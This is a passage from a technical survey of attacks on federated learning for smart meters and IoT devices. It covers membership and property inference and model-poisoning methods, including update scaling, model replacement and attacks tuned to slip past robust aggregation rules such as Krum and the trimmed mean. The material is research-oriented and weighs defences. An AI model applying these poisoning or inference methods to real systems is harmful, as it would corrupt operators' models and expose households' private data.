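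Fixed groups of devices are also vulnerable to an attack by Lam and colleagues, described by Pasquini and colleagues, in which the server sends the same model every round and compares the sums. If three meters send updates of 5, 9 and 4, the sum is 18. If the third meter is absent from the next round and the sum falls to 14, its update was 4. The attack works only if clients reuse the same data and the server can identify who took part. Pasquini and colleagues consider it inapplicable to large phone deployments, where most users take part only once. But the meters behind one gateway may take part in every round, and the gateway can detect which of them are offline.

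## Inferring membership and hidden attributes

Many attackers need only one fact, such as whether a patient took part in a study or whether a home has an electric car. Reconstructing a household's readings requires getting hundreds of numbers right. Attacks that infer a single fact can work even with large batches and many local steps, which usually prevent gradient inversion.

### Five questions about a client's data

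| Attack | Question | What the attacker needs | Example for a smart meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-level membership inference | Did this client train on this exact record? | The record | Was this day's load curve in the training data? |
| User-level membership inference | Did anyone train on this person's data? | Some data from that person | Did this household take part? |
| Source inference | Which client holds this training record? | The record | Which meter produced this curve? |
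| Property inference | Do the client's data have a feature that the model wasn't trained to predict? | Labelled examples with and without the feature | Does the home have an electric car? |
| Attribute inference | What is the missing value in a partly known record? | The rest of the record | What was the load at 3 a.m. that day? |

For a single meter, record-level membership usually reveals the least, because the attacker must already have the day's readings and learns only that the meter trained on them. Membership matters more when belonging to the training group is itself sensitive. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song et al., 2018) gives the example of a model trained on patients with a certain disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis. User-level membership then matters most, because a wristband produces thousands of records and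 any one of them places the patient in the group. The server normally knows which devices take part, so this threat comes mainly from other clients and from people who use the finished model.

Source inference can link anonymous data to the client it came from. If a utility publishes load curves without names, a server that trains on the same customers' meters could check which client's model fits each curve best. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) calls this server malicious, but Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedMIA*, call it honest-but-curious. The second term fits better because the server can carry out the attack while following the protocol.

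Property inference is usually the most revealing attack on a household, because the attacker needs none of its readings and learns something new. Attribute inference is harder to judge, because an attacker can use a good model to guess attributes of people whose data was never in it. If homes with electric heating use more power in January, anyone can learn this from the model and guess the heating of a home that never took part. Melis and colleagues therefore argue that a privacy violation requires the attacker to learn more about the training records than about other records of the same class. By that standard, attribute inference violates privacy only if the attacker guesses more accurately for participants than for comparable people outside the training data.

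### Tests for membership

In the simplest membership test, the attacker labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, because training lowers the loss on the records it uses. But a record not used in training can also have a low loss if it is easy to predict.

The likelihood-ratio test corrects for this by asking how the loss on this particular record would look in either case:

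Λ = p(observed loss | trained on the record) / p(observed loss | not trained on it)

Suppose a household had a party that ran past midnight. Models that didn't train on that day have an average loss of 0.9 on it, and models that did have 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. On an ordinary day the averages are 0.10 and 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the attacked model's loss is 0.55 on the party day and 0.05 on the ordinary day, a threshold of 0.3 labels only the ordinary day a member. With normal distributions, the likelihood ratio in favor of membership is about 400 for the party day and only 1.4 for the ordinary one. Unusual days are therefore more exposed, and they are probably also the days a household would most like to keep private.

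To estimate the two distributions, the attacker trains shadow models, which are copies of the model trained on similar data, some with the record and some without. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026), which tests models for remote-sensing images, splits the training data at random 32 times, trains a model on each split and attacks each model using the other 31 models as shadow models. Training shadow models takes a lot of computing and, like *TS-Inverse*, requires a sample of similar data.

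Federated training gives an attacker information that the finished model alone does not. Every client receives a series of global models, and a server without secure aggregation also receives each client's update in every round. An attacker can track the loss on a record across the global models, an idea used by one of the attacks in *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration* (2023). The attacker can also check whether a client's update points in the direction that would reduce the loss on the record, or compare that update with those of other clients.

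Sometimes an update directly reveals what was in the training data, as McMahan and colleagues acknowledged for typed words. Melis and colleagues exploited this leak in a model trained on the location histories of 15,548 people in New York, whose updates showed which places were in the batch. The attacker, the only other participant, classified a history as a member if all its places appeared in a single update. The attack never missed a member, and with 100 histories per batch, 99% of those it classified as members were correct. With 2,000 per batch, so many places appeared in each update that only 62% were correct.

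### Early results: repeated snapshots and active attacks

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, exploited the way gradient descent works. Training pushes the gradient of the loss on its own records towards zero, so the gradient on a record the model has seen tends to be smaller than on one it hasn't. Their attack goes like this:

1. The attacker runs the candidate record through a saved snapshot of the model and computes the output, the loss, the intermediate values and the gradient for every layer.
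2. It repeats this for every snapshot it has, which in the experiments meant five.
3. It feeds the results to a neural network that estimates the probability of membership. The attacker has trained this network on records that it knows to be members or non-members.

Four participants trained each model. The table shows how often the attack was right when half of the test records were members, so guessing would score 50%.

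| Data and model | Server, passive | Server, active | Client, passive | Client, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, AlexNet | 85.1% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100 images, DenseNet | 79.2% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Texas hospital discharge records | 66.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Online shopping records | 72.4% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

The active attacker uses gradient ascent. It takes the model W and moves it in the direction that increases the loss on the candidate record x:

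W ← W + γ · ∂Lₓ/∂W

where γ sets the size of the step. If a client holds the record, its next round of training sharply reduces the loss again. If no client does, nothing specifically pushes the loss back down, and repeating the step widens the difference. A client can do this by uploading the altered weights as its own update. A server can also isolate its target by never sending it the averaged model, so that the target's model stores more about its own data. The table's active-server column combines both methods. Isolation gives one client a different model from the rest, so the signed hashes described in the previous section would expose it.

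Membership inference was much more accurate on later snapshots of the model than on early ones. For AlexNet, a passive server that observed five epochs up to the 25th inferred membership correctly 57.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for five epochs between the 100th and the 300th. Gradient inversion, by contrast, works best on an untrained model. A client that leaves training early therefore avoids much of the membership risk but has already taken part in the rounds where inversion works best.

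A client attacker sees only the combined model, so other participants dilute the signal. The attack's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. These figures are rough because the paper reporting them gives two values for four participants, 76.7% and 73.1%, and because the dataset was too small to avoid overlap between the clients' image sets.

Overfitting, the common explanation for membership leaks, clearly contributes to them, but the early results suggest that model size matters too. AlexNet, which classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 44% of new ones, leaked the most. But when Nasr and colleagues attacked finished models trained in one place, DenseNet leaked more than ResNet (74.3% against 64.3%), although the two had similar gaps between training and test accuracy. DenseNet had about 25.6 million weights and ResNet 1.7 million, and Nasr and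 colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's capacity to memorise. A forecasting model with 16,608 weights should have less capacity to memorise, though it could still overfit if it makes many passes over a single household's history.

The weakest point in the design is that the attacker in the federated experiments already had half of each client's training records and knew they were members. A utility might have such data for some of its customers, but few other attackers would. Nasr and colleagues also describe a version that needs no known members and instead sorts records into two clusters. It was 71.2% accurate on a fully trained DenseNet, but they didn't report results for it in federated training.

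### Accuracy and false alarms

The passive server's 79.2% accuracy on DenseNet comes from a test in which half the records were members. Positive results are less reliable when members are rarer. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 records, of which 100 are members, so the prior probability of membership is 1%. A test that finds 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members gives 10 correct positive results and 99 false ones, so only about 9% of its positive results are correct. For the DenseNet attack, the figure would be about 4% if it made errors equally often on members and non-members.

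The prior depends on the question. If an attacker wants to know whether a household took part, and 30% of the town's homes did, a positive result from the same test is right 81% of the time. In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks offer little guarantee about the false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are wrong. They design an attack that limits this rate.

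Average accuracy also does not show who is at risk. One attack might identify 10% of members without any false alarms and call everyone else a non-member. Another might be right 55% of the time on members and non-members alike. Both have an accuracy of 55% on a balanced test, but the first exposes some people with certainty and the second is hardly better than guessing about anyone. Researchers therefore now prefer to report the true-positive rate (the share of members found) at a very low false-positive rate, often 0.1%, though some recent papers do not. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) compares attacks by accuracy, and *Res-MIA* (2026) gives the false-positive rate only at the threshold where an attack finds 80% of members. The baseline in *Res-MIA*, a loss-based test on a federated image classifier, has an accuracy of 69% but wrongly flags 38% of non-members at that threshold. If 1% of the records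 tested were members, 98% of its positive results would be wrong.

### Using the other clients as a reference

Zhu and colleagues developed a version of the likelihood-ratio test that needs no shadow models or known members. An honest-but-curious server cannot tell how a client's update would look if the client had trained on the candidate record, but it can estimate how the update would look without that record. Because the clients' data do not overlap, the server can use the other clients' updates as examples of such updates.

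1. In each round, the server computes the gradient of the loss on the candidate record and its cosine similarity to every client's update.
2. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities for the clients other than the target.
3. Assuming a normal distribution, it works out what share of non-member updates would be less similar to the record's gradient than the target's update is.
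4. It averages this share over all rounds and calls the record a member if the average exceeds a threshold.

If the target's similarity is 0.06 in some round and the others have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the target is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and scores 0.994. Under the test's assumptions, a non-member's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one round proves little. Over 300 independent rounds, a non-member's average score would stay within a few hundredths of 0.5, and a member that averaged 0.6 would stand out. Training rounds aren't independent, so averaging helps less in practice, but it still matters for fixed sensors that take part in every round.

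Step 2 also discards any other client whose similarity is more than three standard deviations above the mean, in case that client holds the record. With the ten clients of the main experiments, this rule can never apply as written, because no value among nine can be more than √8 (about 2.8) standard deviations from their mean.

The attack found 68.7% of the members in CIFAR-100 with a ResNet18 after 300 rounds with ten clients, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.4% for a loss-threshold attack. On DermNet, a set of photographs of skin conditions, it found 62.3% with AlexNet and 31.8% with ResNet18. It found only 4.5% when the clients were training an image generator.

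These results also show that an average measure such as the AUC can be misleading. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the skin photographs, the attack on ResNet18 had an AUC of 0.62 and found almost a third of the members. A loss threshold applied to AlexNet had a higher AUC, 0.68, but found only 0.3% of them.

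In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested the attack alongside six others, also using a ResNet18, CIFAR-100, ten clients and IID data. It was still the strongest at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but it found 12.4% of members instead of 68.7%. The others found between 2.2% and 10.6%. They trained for 100 rounds instead of 300, which probably explains part of the difference, since they observed that the loss gap between members and non-members widens considerably after 60 rounds. Because the two studies got such different results for the same attack, neither number is a safe estimate for another system. The table shows what the rates would mean in practice.

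| Attack | Members found | Non-members flagged | Positive results that are right, 50% prior | Positive results that are right, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| Loss-based test in *Res-MIA* | 80% | 38% | 68% | 2% |
| FedMIA, rerun by Bai and colleagues | 12.4% | 0.1% | 99% | 56% |
| FedMIA, Zhu and colleagues | 68.7% | 0.1% | More than 99% | 87% |

This attack was much stronger on non-IID data. As Bai and colleagues made the mix of classes more uneven across clients, the share of members found rose from 12.6% to 26.5%, 58.6% and finally 76.0%. Part of this increase may come from recognising a client's most common class rather than individual records, which would be closer to property inference than to membership inference. For example, if one client holds most of the photographs of foxes, its update will resemble the gradient of almost any fox photograph.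 In *Find a Scapegoat*, uneven data slightly lowered the accuracy of a passive attack on the Texas hospital records, from 64.3% to 61.6%, so the effect depends on the attack and the data. The same study reached 89.7% by poisoning the training, which a later section covers.

Secure aggregation removes the individual updates that the reference method needs. Bai and colleagues tested something similar by attacking the combined model of a group of clients instead of a single client's model. The share of members found by Zhu and colleagues' attack fell from 12.4% to 1.5%, but the share found by an attack that follows a record's loss over many rounds rose from 10.5% to 13.3%. So aggregation doesn't remove the signal from repeated snapshots, at least for a group drawn from ten clients. Secure aggregation also doesn't help against a server that departs from the protocol, like the one in *Active Membership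 Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023), which puts crafted weights into the global model to test for a chosen record.

The likelihood-ratio test did best on genomic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), which uses a challenge organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that the test found 92.3% of members at a false-positive rate of at most 1%. But there were only 13 members and 103 non-members, so the test found 12 members with at most one false alarm. Even with no false alarms, the underlying false-positive rate could be almost 3%. Weak noise (ε = 200) was enough to reduce the detection rate to zero, although an attack that combined several signals still found four members.

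### Facts that the model was never meant to learn

In property inference, the attacker doesn't need the victim's records at all. Melis and colleagues' attacker is another client, which uses its own labelled data:

1. In each round, it computes updates on the current global model from batches with the property and from batches without it.
2. It trains a classifier, usually a random forest of 50 decision trees, to tell the two kinds of update apart.
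3. It subtracts its own update from the change in the global model, which leaves the combined update of the other clients, and gives this to the classifier.
4. For a property of a client's whole dataset, it averages the classifier's scores over all rounds.

With two participants, a model trained on faces to recognise gender, age or smiles also revealed whether the people in a batch were black or wore sunglasses, with AUCs of 0.91 or more for all the properties tested. A model that predicted the scores of health-related reviews revealed the reviewed doctor's specialty almost perfectly. The attacker could also see when a property appeared, because the scores of the attacker's classifier rose when training on photographs of people of the same gender began at iteration 500 and fell when it stopped at iteration 1,500. A meter or wristband that keeps training on new data would presumably reveal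 changes in the same way, such as the week in which someone began using a medical device at night.

The attack didn't depend on overfitting. On a set of student essays and reviews, it inferred the writer's gender with an AUC of 0.98 after only two passes through the data, while the model performed well on new texts. Melis and colleagues explain that networks learn to separate many features unrelated to their task, especially in the lower layers. An attacker can strengthen the inference by training its own copy of the model to predict the property as well as the main label and uploading the result, which still follows the protocol. Sending only 10% of the gradient values lowered the AUC for inferring a writer's home region from 0.93 to 0.84, but dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, made the attack stronger.

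The property inference attack by Melis and colleagues became weaker as the number of participants grew. With the updates of a dozen clients combined, its AUC on faces was about 0.8, and it fell further with more clients, although some reviewers could still be recognised by their vocabulary among 30 participants. Under FedAvg, with three or five participants and one client whose photographs showed the same person 80% of the time, the attacker detected two of the people tested and missed two others. Melis and colleagues stress that an attacker who sees only the sum of the updates may not know whose data has the property.

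These limits apply to clients that attack other clients. A server that receives individual updates is in a stronger position, like the attacker in the two-party experiments, and it knows which client sent each update.

A steady habit may be recoverable even when mixing makes single records hard to recover. Suppose a household charges its car every night, so that its scaled 3 a.m. reading is 0.9 in every window. Two windows contribute to a neuron in a fully connected first layer with c = 0.5 and c = 0.3, as in the earlier example. The weight gradient for that reading is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.72 and the bias gradient is 0.8, so dividing the first by the second gives exactly 0.9. The result would be the same with a thousand windows or after several local steps of plain gradient descent, as long as the bias gradient isn't zero. Real readings vary, which makes the result less accurate, especially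 when positive and negative errors nearly cancel. This is arithmetic and not an experiment, but it suggests that larger batches protect a household's single days better than its routine. Melis and colleagues point out that noise calibrated to hide single records has the same limitation, because a property belongs to many records at once.

Researchers have also studied these attacks in IoT systems. ElZemity and Arief list a user-level inference attack by Chen and colleagues, an analysis of user-level inference in a wireless IoT network, and a study by Shen and colleagues of property inference in blockchain-assisted training at the edge of the network. The experiments above used hospital records, skin photographs, genomic data and location histories, which resemble the data that some health and tracking devices hold. Electricity readings differ from all of these. Two homes may have similar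 load curves, and one home's curves are similar from day to day. This should make it harder to prove that a particular day's readings from a meter were used in training, and easier to learn what kind of household the meter serves.

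## Poisoning the global model: how it works and how many clients it takes

The attacks described so far are meant to reveal information about the clients' data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tries to change the shared model, usually through clients it controls. This is possible in ordinary federated learning because the data stay on the device, so the server can't check whether an update came from real records.

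An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, and a targeted attack makes it misclassify particular inputs or classes. A backdoor causes errors only on inputs that carry a trigger, a feature the attacker has chosen. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) separates artificial triggers, which someone has to add to the input, from semantic triggers, which occur naturally, such as a striped background in a photo of a car. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

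Both kinds of damage are hard to see. A backdoored model scores normally on ordinary test data. An untargeted attack lowers test accuracy, but an operator whose model reaches 80% may never find out that it could have reached 85%.

### Altered data and altered updates

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training records but not the client's software. The standard example is label flipping, which in a ten-class problem turns class 0 into class 9, class 1 into class 8 and so on. Raj P V and colleagues describe a refinement that swaps the labels of classes with similar average features. A forecasting meter has no class labels to flip, since its target is a later reading. The attacker would have to falsify the readings, perhaps just by placing a heater next to a temperature sensor.

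In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software, or has its keys, and writes the update directly. This is much more powerful than data poisoning, because a data poisoner can only send what unmodified training software computes from false data, and some updates can't be produced from any data.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, compared poisoned training data with altered model updates on a classifier of handwritten digits, with 20 of 100 devices under the attacker's control. They used the strongest data poisoning method then available to produce 240 poisoned records, which took ten days on a graphics card. Spread over the 20 devices, these records raised the error of a model trained by plain averaging from 10% to 15%. Altered updates from the same number of devices raised the error to 54%, or 69% if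 the attacker knew what the honest devices were sending.

### Why one client can set the average

Suppose ten clients have equal weight and a model has one weight that nine honest clients each want to raise by 0.1. The attacker wants it to fall by 0.5. It sends ten times that, −5.0, and the average is (9 × 0.1 − 5.0) / 10 = −0.41. If it also knows what the others sent, it can cancel their contribution by sending −5.9, and the average is exactly −0.5. For a cohort of n clients, the attacker sends

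u = n · t − (sum of the honest updates)

where t is the change it wants. More honest clients don't help, because the attacker only has to multiply by a larger number.

An attacker can use the same scaling to replace the whole model at once. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this model replacement attack, in which the attacker trains a backdoored model and multiplies its difference from the global model by n/η, where η is the server's learning rate. Clients usually don't know n or η, but an attacker can estimate the factor by trial and error.

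Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that an attacker can also overstate its record count if the server weights clients by those counts. An attacker that gains half the total weight this way can send −1.1 instead of −5.9 and still get an average of −0.5. The smaller update looks much less unusual, so a server that checks only updates may miss the attack.

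### Rules that limit outliers

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. The literature often calls such rules Byzantine-robust. A Byzantine client may send anything, because of an attacker or a fault, so these rules can also protect a model from a broken sensor.

Suppose five clients send changes of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 and −5.9 for one weight. The four honest values average about 0.098. The table shows the result of applying each rule to all five values, assuming a clipping limit of 0.12 and one attacker. The last column gives the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured without an attack, on CIFAR-10 images spread unevenly over 1,000 clients.

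| Rule | Result in the example | What the server must know or assume | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.10 | Every client is honest | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | 0.054 | A sensible limit on the length of an update | 86.6% |
| Median | 0.09 | Fewer than half of the updates are malicious | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.09 | An upper bound on the number of attackers | 86.6% |
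| Krum | 0.09 | An upper bound on the number of attackers, below about half | 46.9% |

Norm clipping shortens updates that exceed a length limit, as in differential privacy, but adds no noise. The server multiplies each update u by min(1, τ/‖u‖), where τ is the limit, and then averages the results. If a tenth of the cohort is malicious, the attackers can contribute at most a tenth of τ to the average. The server doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers, but clipping doesn't change a harmful update that is no longer than τ.

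With the median and the trimmed mean, the server combines the clients' values for each weight separately. The median is the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops the β largest and β smallest values and averages the rest. β has to be at least the number of attackers, which the server can only guess. Fang and colleagues found that a larger β weakened their attack but slightly raised the error when there was no attack, so an operator has a reason to set β too low.

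Krum compares whole updates. With m updates and at most c attackers, it works like this:

1. For each update, the server finds the m − c − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to them.
3. It keeps the update with the smallest total and discards all the others.

In the example, m is 5 and c is 1, so each value is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The sum of squared distances for 0.09 is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002, the smallest of the five, while the sum for −5.9 is about 72. Multi-Krum, a variant that keeps several updates and averages them, restored the accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test to 86.2%.

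Krum's low accuracy in the table comes from non-IID data, because it keeps a single client's update, which poorly represents 1,000 different clients. The median has a milder form of the same problem. If three of ten homes charge an electric car at night and each raises some weight by 0.5, while the other seven leave it unchanged, the average change is 0.15 but the median change is 0, so the model never learns about night charging. Zhang and colleagues list balanced IID data as an assumption of the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, but household data will rarely satisfy it.

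These rules also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Krum requires a lot of computation for a large cohort because it compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 updates.

### Attacks that stay inside the accepted range

An attacker who sent 0.07 instead of the conspicuous −5.9 in the example would get the same result from the median or the trimmed mean, because either value would be the lowest and its exact size does not affect the result. If a fifth honest client had sent 0.11 in the attacker's place, both rules would have returned 0.10 instead of 0.09. The rules therefore limit the damage per round but do not eliminate it, and the attacker can push in the same direction in every round.

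In Fang and colleagues' attack, the attacker works out whether honest training would raise or lower each weight. If the weight would rise, all malicious clients send values just below the lowest honest one. If it would fall, they send values just above the highest. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and send low values, and the honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A trimmed mean with β = 20 drops the 20 false values and the 20 highest honest ones. The average of the remaining 60 is about 0.42σ below the true mean, and the median of all 100 values is about 0.32σ below it. If the honest updates would on average raise the weight by 0.2σ, both rules lower it instead.

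Krum keeps only one update, so attacking it requires a different method. The attacker moves a copy of the current global model a distance λ in the wrong direction on every weight, and has its other clients send almost identical copies. With 100 clients, 20 of them controlled by the attacker, Krum scores each update by its distance to its 78 nearest neighbours. The copies supply 19 of these, so the false update only has to be fairly close to 59 honest ones. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until a trial run of Krum picks the false update.

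An attacker that can't see the honest devices' updates estimates them from the updates its own devices would send if they were honest. The table shows error rates when 20 of 100 devices are malicious in every round. In the label-flipping column, those 20 devices trained normally, but on data with flipped labels.

| Data | Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Altered updates, attacker sees only its own devices | Altered updates, attacker sees all devices |
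|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Handwritten digits | Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Handwritten digits | Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| Images of colorectal tissue | Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| Images of colorectal tissue | Trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| Images of colorectal tissue | Median | 17% | 17% | 57% | 63% |
| Breast cancer records, 30 measurements each | Krum | 3% | 14% | 17% | 17% |
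| Breast cancer records, 30 measurements each | Trimmed mean | 2% | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| Breast cancer records, 30 measurements each | Median | 3% | 4% | 17% | 18% |

The breast cancer records are closest to what a small sensor model would handle. Attacks did less damage there, but the error still rose at least fivefold when the attacker altered updates. The rules have convergence guarantees, but as Fang and colleagues explain, these ignore constant factors and describe only how the error shrinks as data and clients grow, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still be useless.

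Other attacks are harder to detect. In "A Little Is Enough", also published in 2019, the attacker computes the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each weight and submits a value z standard deviations from the mean. It picks z so that the false values, together with the honest values even further out in the same direction, form a majority. With 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, a majority is 51, so 31 honest values must lie further out than the false ones. If the honest values are normally distributed, z ≈ 0.29. The median then shifts by almost as much as under Fang's attack, although every false value is close to the mean.

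Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed an attack on distance-based rules, Min-Max, in 2021. Its false update is the honest average plus the largest possible push γ in a harmful direction p, subject to a limit:

‖(average + γ · p) − gⱼ‖ ≤ the largest distance between any two honest updates, for every honest update gⱼ

This limit is loose when a model has many weights. If honest updates scatter independently around their average, two of them are about √2 times as far from each other as each is from the average. An attacker who starts at the average can therefore shift every weight by a full standard deviation before its update is farther from the honest updates than they typically are from each other.

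The median and Krum are also vulnerable because they limit only how far the result can be from the true average. If the true average is short, a result within that distance can point the opposite way, and training makes the model worse. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, called inner product manipulation.

One response is to give the server some clean data. Fang and colleagues tested a server that holds 100 validation examples and discards the updates that most increase the loss on them. With the trimmed mean, this brought the error on digits under their attack down from 23% to 12%, its level without an attack, but with Krum the error only fell from 72% to 58%. FLTrust, a later rule described by Zhang and colleagues, trains a reference update on clean data and weights each client by the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, with negative values set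 to zero. It doesn't need an honest majority, but it needs clean data that resemble the clients' own. A utility could presumably collect these from a few test homes, and the rule would then favour households that behave like those homes.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later worked with two researchers at Google, which runs federated learning on its phone keyboard, to ask whether such attacks matter in practice. They concluded that the assumptions in earlier work were far from realistic. Studies of untargeted attacks typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20 to 50% of the clients, in a population of 50 to 100 that all took part in every round. For a keyboard with about a billion installations, even 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones.

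Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that, in systems with thousands to billions of clients and small cohorts, an attacker could realistically control no more than 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into each device and stay there undetected. At their price of about $25 per phone, buying 0.01% of a billion devices would cost $2.5 million, not including the work of taking them over.

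They then ran existing and new attacks at these fractions. Their own model poisoning attack trains the global model to increase the loss, then scales the resulting update to whatever size the aggregation rule will accept. Under plain averaging, it multiplies the update by a very large number. The table gives the accuracies from the paper's introduction. Purchase is a set of shopping records, and FEMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits grouped by writer.

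| Data | Clients | Cohort | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in production. The data poisoning columns support this, but a system that loses nine or ten points of accuracy to a handful of clients is hard to call robust. The paper is also inconsistent about FEMNIST, because a later section gives losses of about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning. The CIFAR-10 figure must come from a different population or a simulated rate of participation, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

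The measure of damage also favours the defender. The paper defines the loss as the difference between the best accuracy the model reaches in any round without an attack and the best it reaches with one. By the paper's own account, a single scaled update permanently ruins the model under plain averaging, so the figure mostly reflects how well training had gone before the attacker was first selected. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients malicious, a malicious client is selected on average once in 200 rounds. An operator who tests every global model can go back to the best one. But the paper also argues that untargeted attacks are dangerous because operators lack reliable benchmarks, which they would need to tell which round was best.

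Their results for robust aggregation rules are more convincing. At the realistic fractions, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point under norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even with 1% of clients malicious, the loss was mostly below one point. After 5,000 rounds of the strongest model poisoning attack with 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than five points under clipping and was unaffected under the other two rules. Clipping did about as well as the rules that need more computation in most tests, and better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST with 10% of clients malicious.

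They also suggest capping the number of records each client may train on. The cap works against data poisoning, where uncompromised software enforces it, but a model poisoner would ignore it.

The argument depends on the scale and security of phones, so it applies only partly to other devices. In a factory where 50 gateways train in every round, one hijacked gateway is 2% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider federations of up to 100 members, but regard model poisoning there as impractical because the members are banks or hospitals with contracts and professional IT staff. An unattended gateway has neither protection. They also assume that operators keep out fake clients, but doing so is a separate problem for cheap devices.

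Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled the matter, partly because researchers still use different set-ups. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, in 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round, an arrangement Shejwalkar and colleagues object to. The most effective attacks on handwritten digits were subtle ones such as "A Little Is Enough", while on CIFAR-10 random noise and reversed updates were among the strongest. Fang and colleagues had found random noise almost harmless, but they drew the noise from the distribution of honest models, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe noise whose size the attacker chooses. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that results on the digits can overstate how well a method generalises to harder data, so the CIFAR-10 ranking is probably the better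 guide.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) largely agrees with Shejwalkar and colleagues. It argues that a small fraction of malicious clients is more realistic because taking over devices at scale is costly, and that experiments with a fixed number of malicious clients in every round may misrepresent how well attacks work. *XFED* (2026) presents a model poisoning attack on robust aggregation rules without assuming that malicious clients coordinate.

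### Sampling, knowledge and uneven data

Random sampling can also help the attacker, because robust rules depend on the number of attackers in the cohort, not in the population. Suppose 10% of a large population is malicious and each cohort has ten clients. A trimmed mean that removes one value at each end is enough for the average cohort, which has one attacker, but about 26% of cohorts will contain two or more. The median fails when five of the ten are malicious, which happens in about one round in 600. Small cohorts therefore need rules that tolerate more attackers than the average number, and bad connections can make a cohort smaller than planned, for example by losing half the updates.

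Fang and colleagues found that their attacks became effective once roughly 10 to 15% of the participating devices were malicious, which would be two or three gateways in a network of 20. Poisoning more rounds also raised the error, so an attacker benefits from having devices that are always online.

Knowledge of the other clients helps too, but attackers can do without much of it. An attacker who saw only its own devices often produced error rates close to those of an attacker who saw every device. With 100 devices, 20 of them malicious, the attacker with the limited view correctly guessed the direction of honest training for 76% of the weights. Knowing the aggregation rule mattered more in some cases. An attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, while one designed for Krum raised the error of the trimmed mean only from 12% to 15%.

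Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows all the clients' data, but on a radio link the attacker may not need it. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a malicious participant can overhear the updates honest clients broadcast and shape its own to pass the server's checks. This works only if the updates are unencrypted or the attacker has the key. Wan, Qu and colleagues knew of no widely reported attack of this kind outside research.

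Non-IID data generally make poisoning easier. Honest clients' updates vary more, so a malicious update can deviate further before it looks unusual. Fang and colleagues found that error rates for the trimmed mean and the median rose as the data became more uneven, both with and without an attack. In one attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the malicious clients send no false values but all copy one honest client's update, so that client counts several times and the others count for less. If the copied client is an empty holiday flat, the model shifts towards empty flats, and testing updates individually would reveal nothing wrong.

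### How long a backdoor lasts

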